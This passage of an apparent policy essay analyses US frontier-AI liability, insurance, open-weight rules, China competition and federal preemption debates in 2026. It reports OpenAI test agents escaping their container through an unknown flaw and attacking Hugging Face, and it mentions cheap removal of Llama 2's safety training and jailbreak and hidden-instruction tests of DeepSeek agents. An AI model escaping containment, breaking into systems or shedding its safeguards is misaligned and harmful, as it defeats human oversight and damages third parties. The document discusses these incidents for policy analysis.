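Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited version in 2025. PYMNTS reports that her bill would shield developers, on certain conditions, when licensed professionals use their products. A patient harmed by a doctor's mistaken use of an AI tool would then sue the doctor. The shield would not have protected OpenAI in July, since no professional was using the agents. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some state proposals go further and offer safe harbors to companies that follow recognised risk-management practices, such as NIST's.

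Shielding a company from liability when it has taken the required precautions makes sense if those precautions are good and an inspector checks them. Otherwise the company can stop improving its precautions once it has done the paperwork. Courts usually treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of reasonable care but not proof, because the regulation may be out of date. That is the better rule for frontier models, since a safety standard could easily be a year old by the time a court applied it.

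### Two cases against developers

By early December 2026, Bonta had sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing. He has strong evidence, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and its staff did not act on the June alert. OpenAI can reply that its agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. That reply seems weak, because the test was meant to measure how well the models exploited software flaws, so OpenAI could have foreseen that they might find one in their own container.

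A judgment would give developers their first legal guidance on how securely they must contain a model, but many cases of this kind end in settlements, which would not provide that guidance.

A group of nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12 to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

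California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs seek a court order or repayment, but not damages. They must show that they lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that a medical association had met this test by spending staff time to counter an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may be able to do the same. Persuading a judge to stop a whole industry will be much harder. The companies will argue that a warning about future danger does not make today's research unfair, and that a decision this large belongs to legislators. Even a failed suit could force the companies to hand over internal documents if it reached the discovery stage.

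### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company with $50 billion in assets that causes $1 trillion in damage can pay only 5% of it. Once the damage passes $50 billion, the company also has no financial reason to prevent more, because it loses everything either way.

Suppose this company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing the $1 trillion disaster, and a $40 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would save society an average of $500 million a year, so the company ought to take it. Whether it does depends on the liability rule:

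| Rule | Company's choice | Cost of precaution | Expected damages paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | No precaution | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Strict liability | Takes precaution | $40 million | $25 million | $65 million |
| Negligence | No precaution | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |
| Negligence | Takes precaution | $40 million | $0 | $40 million |

Under strict liability the company saves money by skipping the precaution. Under negligence it saves money by taking it, because a careful company owes nothing. If the precaution cost more than $50 million, the company would skip it under both rules. The economist Steven Shavell described this difference between the two rules in 1986. It is an argument against relying on strict liability alone for the largest disasters, as the CLAIM Act would. Negligence loses its advantage if the court doesn't know which precaution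 the company should have taken, and with a new technology the court often won't know.

The problem is worse for specialised AI companies, because Google could pay much more than 5%. The threat of damages does not deter anyone from risking human extinction, since no one would be left to sue.

Weil proposes raising the damages in smaller cases to make up for disasters no company could pay for. If one escape in 10,000 would cause $1 trillion in damage, each escape carries an expected loss of $100 million. The company would bear only $5 million of that, so a court could add the other $95 million whenever an escape did minor harm. But the US Supreme Court has held that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's actual loss, and an extra $95 million for an escape that did $1 million of damage would be 95 times the loss.

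### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could instead require developers to carry liability insurance, as most states do with drivers. The insurer would charge more for a dangerous model, so the developer would pay for the risk every year instead of only after a disaster. The insurer would also want to inspect the developer's precautions.

Insurance against such harm is hard to price. A fair premium is at least the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. For $1 trillion of cover, that is $10 million a year if the annual probability is 1 in 100,000 and $1 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. Insurers have no record of such losses from which to estimate the probability, and expert surveys are far too rough. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once. American property and casualty insurers together hold only a little over $1 trillion in spare capital,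 so a single disaster could ruin them all.

Nuclear power had the same difficulty in the 1950s. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, each plant buys about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all US reactors contribute, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps their liability there, and Congress would have to decide who pays the rest. A similar pool for AI would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, but it would have to be far larger to cover a $1 trillion loss. With only about five very large developers, each would have to contribute about $20 billion to create a $100 billion pool.

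Haykel also describes a "net", a fund that would compensate victims quickly without deciding who was at fault. The fund would help people with modest losses, but it would deter developers only if those with worse records paid more into it.

### Models that someone else has modified

Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that substantially modifies an AI system would count as its developer. This rule is fair when the modification creates the danger. If a laboratory trains an ordinary model on unpublished research about viruses, the laboratory should be responsible for the capabilities the model gains.

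The original developer's responsibility is harder to settle when someone only removes the safeguards. In 2023, researchers removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model using one graphics chip and less than $200, so anyone who publishes a model's weights can expect users to do the same. One reason to hold the developer liable is that it created the dangerous ability. Another is that the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or have no money. But the developer cannot control the copies and usually earns nothing from them.

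Negligence is a reasonable compromise between strict liability and no liability for developers who publish a model's weights. Few would risk publishing a powerful model if they were strictly liable for every modified copy, but without any liability, a company could avoid responsibility for a dangerous model by giving it away. Under a negligence rule, a developer would have to test the model with its safeguards removed before release and compare it with models already available. It would be liable if it published a model that added a serious danger it had found or should have found, but not for abilities that someone else added later, unless it could have foreseen them.

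## What would these laws cost in competition, open models and rivalry with China?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, argues for disciplining developers through product liability lawsuits rather than licences, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The European Union's strict liability rules for software start on December 9, 2026, but the EU has kept its AI Act as well.

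Sacks mainly objects that only the largest companies could afford to comply with testing and approval rules. Other critics warn that such rules would stop companies from publishing the weights of powerful models, or would let China overtake the United States.

### What compliance would cost

Few people have estimated what it costs to comply with the frontier laws. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute used several language models to estimate the hours needed to comply with New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. The method is crude, and the results are of little use for estimating the cost of the resident evaluators and licensed auditors in the later federal proposals.

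The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. These estimates are for products such as recruitment software, so they are only a rough guide to the cost for a frontier laboratory.

Training costs far more. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 28 million hours of chip time if each chip sustains a quadrillion operations a second. At $4 an hour, that is about $110 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. Cottier and colleagues, working with Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Rinehart's highest figure is about 0.5% of $110 million and 0.06% of $1 billion.

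Audits would increase compliance costs. The table uses a combined cost of $10 million a year for reports, audits and extra safety staff, which is a high guess for most of the disclosure laws.

| Company | Yearly spending on AI development | Share taken by $10 million of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Startup adapting an existing model | $20 million | 50% |
| Just above the FRONTIER Act's spending test for large developers (July text) | $333 million | 3% |
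| Just above its spending test for very large developers | $3.3 billion | 0.3% |

A compliance cost that barely affects a very large developer would cripple a startup, so the effect of these laws on competition depends heavily on which duties apply to which developers.

NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft of the Great American AI Act could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). An auditor who works for several rival laboratories could leak something valuable. But developers already share secrets with cloud companies and outside lawyers under contracts that forbid disclosure, and the law could punish auditors who break similar agreements.

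### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators serve the companies they are meant to control. Sacks used the phrase about Dario Amodei's plan for mandatory testing and a wait between models. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building.

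He had made a related complaint in October about Anthropic's draft bill, which treats a model as frontier if training it took more than 10^25 operations. He predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On the same assumptions as before, a training run of that size costs about $11 million, which a well-funded startup can afford now and many more companies will be able to afford as chips improve.

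The usual reply is that the bills exempt small firms from the expensive duties. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the June draft requires safety plans and audits for large frontier developers. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the startup in the table would not need an audit or a safety framework. It is unclear from the text whether the startup would still have the lighter duties of a frontier developer. Congress could answer much of Sacks's complaint by clarifying this.

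However, exempting every small model would go too far. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that users can download and alter.

Europe's experience with privacy law partly supports Sacks. When the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15%. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that the vendor market became 17% more concentrated, with Google losing less business than its smaller rivals. But the regulation applies to companies of nearly every size, so its effects are good evidence against imposing the same burden on everyone but weaker evidence against a law whose main duties start at $1 billion of spending.

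Despite the thresholds, several provisions would help large companies. A 45-day approval review could exhaust the cash of a company waiting to launch its first product, but would only inconvenience one with other products on sale. California's proposed cap on research computing would favour firms with many customers, and compulsory insurance would favour those that insurers consider financially sound. Large companies can also afford to send experts to every meeting at which officials write the technical standards.

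The leading laboratories would gain the most direct advantage from an exemption from antitrust law. They have asked Congress for one so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and copying of their models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Rivals that find a security flaw should be able to warn one another, but without narrow limits on the exemption, they could also use that cooperation to agree on prices or release dates.

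Some supporters of regulation also distrust the AI companies' motives. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that American AI labs are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Two union leaders called the June draft a "giveaway to the AI industry", though NetChoice had considered the draft's audits too aggressive.

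Hashim makes almost the opposite charge to Sacks's. He thinks business interests made Anthropic's draft too weak, because it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The two charges are compatible, since a rule that covers many competitors but rarely stops anyone's model would suit a market leader. Legislators should therefore be most suspicious of company proposals that combine broad coverage with weak powers. A proposal that would let officials delay the company's own best product, as Amodei's plan would, is harder to explain as self-interest.

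### Why the rules weigh more on open-weight developers

In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models, after the Trump administration considered restricting them. More than 20 technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, signed at first (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*), and the total later passed 250 organisations. The signatories argued that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and contribute to security, and they asked for targeted measures against real risks (Slater, 2026, *Supporting Openness & Safety*).

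OpenAI and Google added their names days later. Anthropic did not, although it said it also opposed blanket bans on open-weight models (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)). Mike Masnick of the technology site Techdirt was unconvinced and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

The underlying problem, Slater explains, is that safety proposals often assume that one company develops a product, controls its distribution and can govern what happens afterwards. Several provisions in the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released on December 2, according to Targeted News Service, rest on this assumption. The open letter's warning about broad restrictions applies to them, although the letter came more than four months before the draft.

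If a law required approval before release, a company that hosts its own model could promise officials that it would release the model gradually, watch for misuse and add a filter if something went wrong. A company that publishes weights could not make these promises because it cannot recall the copies, so officials would reasonably demand more evidence from it before release. Smaller developers might not be able to supply that evidence.

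Liability has a similar effect. If 10,000 organisations run modified copies of a model, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of causing $50 million of damage, the expected damage is $5 million a year. A company that hosted the model could recover that by charging each customer an extra $500 a year, but one that gave the weights away would have no customers to charge, so it might decide not to publish them even if its expected liability were small.

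Fewer open models would also mean less competition for the leading AI laboratories. Any firm with servers can host an open-weight model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. A law that made it impractical to publish open models would remove one of the main limits on what the leading laboratories can charge.

Better drafting can reduce the damage. Slater writes that in recent California debates, open-source developers found mismatches in bills and persuaded legislators to fix them without giving up the safety goals. He adds that this takes technical and legal expertise, which volunteer projects often lack.

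### How well do safeguards survive?

The case for treating open weights more strictly rests on evidence that users can remove the safeguards cheaply, as researchers did with Llama 2. Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were given. One of the American models was also open-weight, so the developer's effort matters as well as its decision to publish, but no developer can monitor what someone does with a private copy.

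A more durable approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed material related to biological threats from models' training data. The models then resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in, with little loss of ability elsewhere. However, they were fairly small, and they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering is also unlikely to work for hacking, because a model that writes good software has already learned most of what hacking requires.

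Developers can measure the remaining risk before they publish. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. That version still performed worse than one of the company's existing closed models, and in biology it added only slightly to what other open models could do.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making something like this a general condition, with models opened in tiers as evidence accumulates that developers can control the risks. The Manhattan Institute would instead require laboratories that want the antitrust exemption to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The evaluation is essential because a fixed schedule alone would force companies to publish whatever they had.

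Neither plan would control foreign models. The Manhattan Institute judges that Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models worldwide. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall thinks the popularity of these models exposes the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. Blocking an American model does little good if an equally dangerous Chinese one is already available, though it could do a great deal if the American model is well ahead.

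### How large is the American lead?

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which, according to CSIS, the administration has tried to achieve partly by removing regulation. The companies behind the July letter warned that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*).

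In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier on its Capabilities Index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Chinese developers have released many models since then, so the present gap may differ. The index covers only models that outsiders can test. VandeHei and Allen relay reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their strongest internal models can no longer be safely released, so the American lead in research is probably longer than the lead in products.

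The next table compares the seven-month average with the delay each type of rule might cause, assuming Chinese developers do not slow down.

| Rule | Possible delay to American research | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and audits | Close to none | Close to none |
| 45-day review before release | Little, because research can continue | Little |
| 75-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Up to 2.5 months per generation | Up to 36% per generation |
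| California's SB 27, on its supporters' optimistic estimate | About a year | More than all of it |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence | Unlimited | All of it |

The China argument is therefore weak against most of the bills before Congress but strong against a unilateral ban. It is also a serious problem for SB 27, which would use up the whole US lead over China if it worked as well as its supporters hope.

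The assumption about China is too pessimistic, because slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese developers somewhat too. They learn from published American research and train models on the output of American ones. Requiring laboratories to protect their model weights would also help preserve the American lead, because anyone who stole the best model could close the gap almost immediately.

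### China's rules and the chip controls

China regulates its AI developers too. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on content, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the government. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content. The second version of China's AI safety framework, published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons, but it is guidance without penalties.

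China's developers have stayed within months of the frontier under a system that resembles licensing, which suggests that a moderate approval rule would not destroy an industry. American proposals could still burden developers more, because checking whether a model can help make a virus is much harder than checking a chatbot's answers about politics.

The United States can also protect its lead by limiting China's access to chips, without giving up safety rules. It has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that a lack of chips was a bigger problem for his company than a lack of money. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Large sales of those chips would probably help Chinese developers more than an American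 reporting law would.

An agreement between the United States and China would remove the disadvantage if both countries kept it. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, planned to discuss AI safety in the autumn of 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has endorsed the British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Neither the planned talks nor the endorsement commits China to anything inspectors could check.

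Supporters of regulation also argue that an accident would hurt the country leading in AI. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* compares AI with nuclear power, where accidents changed public acceptance and regulation for decades. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no detectable deaths, yet American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost three decades. High costs had already reduced orders, so the accident was only part of the reason. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan led Germany to speed up the closure of its reactors, which shows that careful operators can be hurt by an accident elsewhere.

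The attack on Hugging Face has had a mild effect of the same kind. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A much worse accident could lead to a hasty ban that would reduce the United States' lead more than any bill now in Congress would.

### The benefits lost to delay

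VandeHei and Allen report that Amodei confirmed Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next model for six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. The six-week delay is close to the 45-day review in one Senate proposal, which suggests that a market leader could tolerate a review of that length, although Anthropic's delay was voluntary and it chose the timing.

The larger cost may fall on people who would have benefited from the new model, especially through faster medical research. About three million Americans die each year. If a new generation of models would eventually reduce this by 1%, or 30,000 deaths a year, and a 75-day delay postponed the whole benefit by 75 days, about 6,200 more people would die. At $13 million a life, that is a loss of about $80 billion, far more than any developer's lost sales. The delay would be worth it only if it reduced the chance of a pandemic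 that kills a million Americans by more than about 1 in 160, or the chance of everyone in the country dying by more than about 1 in 55,000.

Nobody has measured that 1%, and a delay in AI would not always delay treatment. If laboratories already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test on patients, finding new ones ten weeks later would change little. Medical researchers could also still use a new model during the wait under SB 27 or Amodei's plan, and an approval law could give hospitals and universities supervised access during the review.

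Economists have estimated the harm caused by delaying drugs. Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied the faster FDA reviews that began in 1992, when companies started paying fees for them. Using data on when each drug was approved and how well it sold, they estimated that earlier access to new drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. A similar study of AI would need to trace particular treatments to particular models, which researchers have barely begun to do.

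In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) modelled AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He concluded that, under one standard assumption about how much people value extra income, society should run that risk for about 40 years, which adds up to roughly a one in three chance of extinction. If extra income matters less to people who are already rich than this assumes, society should accept a total risk of only a few per cent. The acceptable risk rises sharply again if AI also helps people live much longer, so the case for delay depends heavily on a medical benefit that nobody can yet estimate.

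## Why has Congress passed no such law, and should one override state laws?

According to Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, complying with AI rules costs more if every state writes its own, and in November 2025 President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard". Members of both parties have since proposed national standards, but they disagree about whether a federal law should override existing state laws. That disagreement is a large part of why Congress has not passed a national standard.

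Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The Constitution puts valid federal laws above state laws, and Congress decides how much states may still regulate. Federal medical privacy rules set a minimum, so states can protect patients more strictly. A 2003 federal law on junk email limited how strict states could be, and it overrode most of a tougher California law that was about to take effect.

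A president cannot override state AI laws alone. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The group is right about the president, because an executive order binds federal officials, not state legislatures. An agency can override state law by regulation only if Congress has given it that power, which Congress has not done for frontier AI.

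### Attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). That margin overstates the opposition, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to drop it only after he lost the support he needed. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a five-year version but backed out because she feared it would override state laws that protect children and musicians. Public Citizen's *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA* attributes the defeat to an alliance that included Democrats, social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals.

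Supporters next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it but said they were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband money. Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, had warned that the order would use interstate commerce "as a pretext". Courts sometimes strike down state laws that burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court has made such cases hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold there, although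 nearly all the farms were in other states.

The Justice Department's first success came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on April 9, 2026 over its AI law, and the department joined the case two weeks later. Jung writes that Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and that the court blocked the law three days after that. The law dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, and the state agreed to the pause before any full trial, so the case is weak evidence that a court would block SB 53 too.

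### What each proposal would override

In June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a narrower draft that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy one. Roll Call reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to override California's law on publishing summaries of training data and part of its watermarking law. The office described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties, but state legislatures could not have strengthened them during those three years.

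The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden named state laws. Anthropic's October draft included language to stop states from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Stanciuc reported that, after the backlash, the company admitted its wording on state laws was "not precise enough". The three bills published in late November and December all leave stronger state laws in force.

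California's AB 1 shows how much the wording of the federal texts matters. According to Newsweek, the bill would send state-assigned evaluators into large developers and let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. The last column of the table gives the most likely reading of each federal text.

| Federal text | State laws it would override | Likely effect on AB 1 |
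|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 4, 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | The state could not suspend training but might still suspend use or release |
| FRONTIER Act, text of July 22, 2026 | Named laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | The evaluators would be at risk, but the power to suspend might survive |
| Anthropic's draft, published October 16, 2026 | State suspensions of models on catastrophic-risk grounds | The state could not suspend a model |
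| SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act, December 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules | AB 1 would survive wherever it was stronger |

The June draft would have left courts to settle many disputes over whether a rule governed development or deployment. For example, a duty to test a model before release could count as a rule on development, because the company does the testing, or as a rule on deployment, because the result determines whether customers get the model. Safety groups complained that the override would reach further in practice than its sponsors suggested.

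### Why it divides people who agree about safety

Preemption is the main concession that supporters of regulation can offer. Technology companies and many Republicans want it, so a sponsor who offers it can ask for audits and incident reports in return. Trahan proposed that trade in June, when Republicans controlled both chambers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised her draft for taking catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously, but opposed overriding state laws. He wanted a national standard that would "protect at least as much as it preempts".

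Americans for Responsible Innovation had already launched advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules the most states could require, instead of a minimum they could exceed. State legislators were also worried, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). These critics wanted to keep the audits and drop preemption, whereas NetChoice supported the effort in general but objected to the audits.

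### The case for one national rule

Developers train one model for the whole country, so they cannot follow California's rules only in California. If SB 27 capped research computing, people in Ohio, who don't elect California's legislators, would also wait longer for the next model. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) held a hearing in September 2025 on whether the country should have a national rule or, in effect, California's.

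A company can meet most differing state requirements at once. For example, one that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours has also met California's 15-day deadline. The burden comes mainly from repeated work. If ten states each required their own $1 million audit, the $10 million total would barely affect the largest developers, but smaller ones would notice it. State requirements could still conflict if one state ordered a company to delete a dangerous model while another ordered it to keep the weights as evidence.

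The federal government also has classified expertise in weapons that the states lack, which is a good reason for its officials to test AI systems for weapons capabilities. But that expertise is little reason to stop New York's financial regulator from checking whether a company followed its own safety framework. Such a check requires no classified information, and the regulator may do it better than an understaffed federal office.

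### The case for a federal minimum

The states acted while Congress was still debating. Trahan points out that if the 2025 ban had passed, Illinois would not have its audit law, and the California and New York laws would have been blocked before they took effect. EFF objected at the time that the ban would have kept states from acting even if Congress did nothing for ten years. Even three years is a long time in AI development. In July 2023 the best public model was GPT-4, which could barely complete a long task alone, and three years later OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

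A federal ceiling on state rules can weaken protection, as it did in banking. In 2004 a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from many state laws against abusive mortgages. The states had noticed the problem first, but they lost some of their power to act on it, and the federal rules that remained were weaker. In 2010, after the mortgage market had collapsed, Congress narrowed the regulator's power to grant such exemptions. State laws would not have prevented the whole crisis, since many of the worst lenders were not national banks.

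Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations raised this worry in a letter to Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer on September 16. They asked Congress to set a "strong floor", let states go further, and not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories included Common Cause and Public Citizen, on the left, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, signed as an individual.

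Some conservatives distrust a national override because they want to protect states' rights, and others because they want to keep state laws on children and chatbots. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, told the Washington Examiner that Congress, not the president, should take the lead on AI (Knox, 2026, *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI*). He objects to governing by executive order, so he could consistently support a national law that Congress had debated.

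Trahan argues that state laws have not harmed the American lead over China, because California has had SB 53 since January and is still home to many of the top companies. That fairly answers the claim that reporting duties would drive developers away, but it proves little about SB 27, which would cost developers far more and which a federal minimum would not override.

Congress could treat the two kinds of state law differently. It could let one federal report or audit replace the equivalent state ones, but only after the federal regulator had issued its rules and hired staff to enforce them. States would lose very little, and companies would avoid most of the repeated work. Congress could then decide separately whether any one state should be able to slow research for the whole country. A general ban on state laws about development would also settle that question, but it would override useful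 laws too.

### How the bills stalled in the Senate

Cruz chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles most of the frontier bills. Stan reported that Cruz cancelled a vote the committee had planned to hold before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. In September he was negotiating with Thune and Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would have overridden state AI laws and created a duty of care. Cruz described his concern as catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, which is narrower than the coalition's.

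The Senate can pass a bill without a roll call if nobody objects, but Cruz objected to the AI Safety Board bill that September, which stopped it. On the same day, the White House hosted the signing of a voluntary accord on AI. An accord can take effect at once, whereas the Safety Board would have needed staff and money. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when it becomes expensive, and the coalition complained in its letter that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

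Rivalry between committees makes agreement harder. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would give the main role to the Energy Department, the AI Kill Switch Act would give it to Homeland Security, and the FRONTIER Act would give it to Commerce. Different committees oversee these departments, so a chair who helps another committee's bill gives up influence over an increasingly important subject. S. 2938 has also spent over a year in Cruz's committee, and Hawley opposed Cruz over the 2025 ban.

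### Trump's changing position

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for national AI legislation. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) found that the outline revealed disagreements among Republicans and gave Congress no clear way to pass anything. According to Mueller's *White House doubles down on AI bill* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, acknowledged that the law would need votes from both parties and called this a "big challenge". Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* describes an unexpected order from Trump as "another wrench in the works".

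The president's statements in the autumn were inconsistent. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A Republican senator who wanted to support a safety bill could not have predicted whether the president would attack it.

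### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs represent rival parts of the AI industry. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025. Public First, which supports tighter rules, followed a few months later. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money does not go to elections.

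The networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who lost in June. One race is not enough to tell whether the money decided the result, but other legislators could see that sponsoring an AI law might hurt their own campaigns.

The industry was less active in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sledge attributes this restraint to public anger over data centres and jobs.

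Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI developers and a few leading executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the election. The total includes Anthropic's donations, so it does not measure how much was given to oppose regulation. It does show that legislators heard about AI regulation mainly from two sets of the companies they would be regulating.

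### What voters told pollsters

Between September 24 and 28, 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States, in a poll with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

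About eight in ten considered it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half felt the same about competing with China. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a different September poll, in which half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The gap of about 14 points is a reason to trust the general direction of these results more than any exact figure.

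People did not have to choose between goals when answering these questions. Someone who wants human control could favour SB 53, a licensing law or a ban, and might change their mind after hearing the drawbacks of each. The results also give little guidance on preemption, since a person can want strict rules without caring whether Congress or California's legislature writes them.

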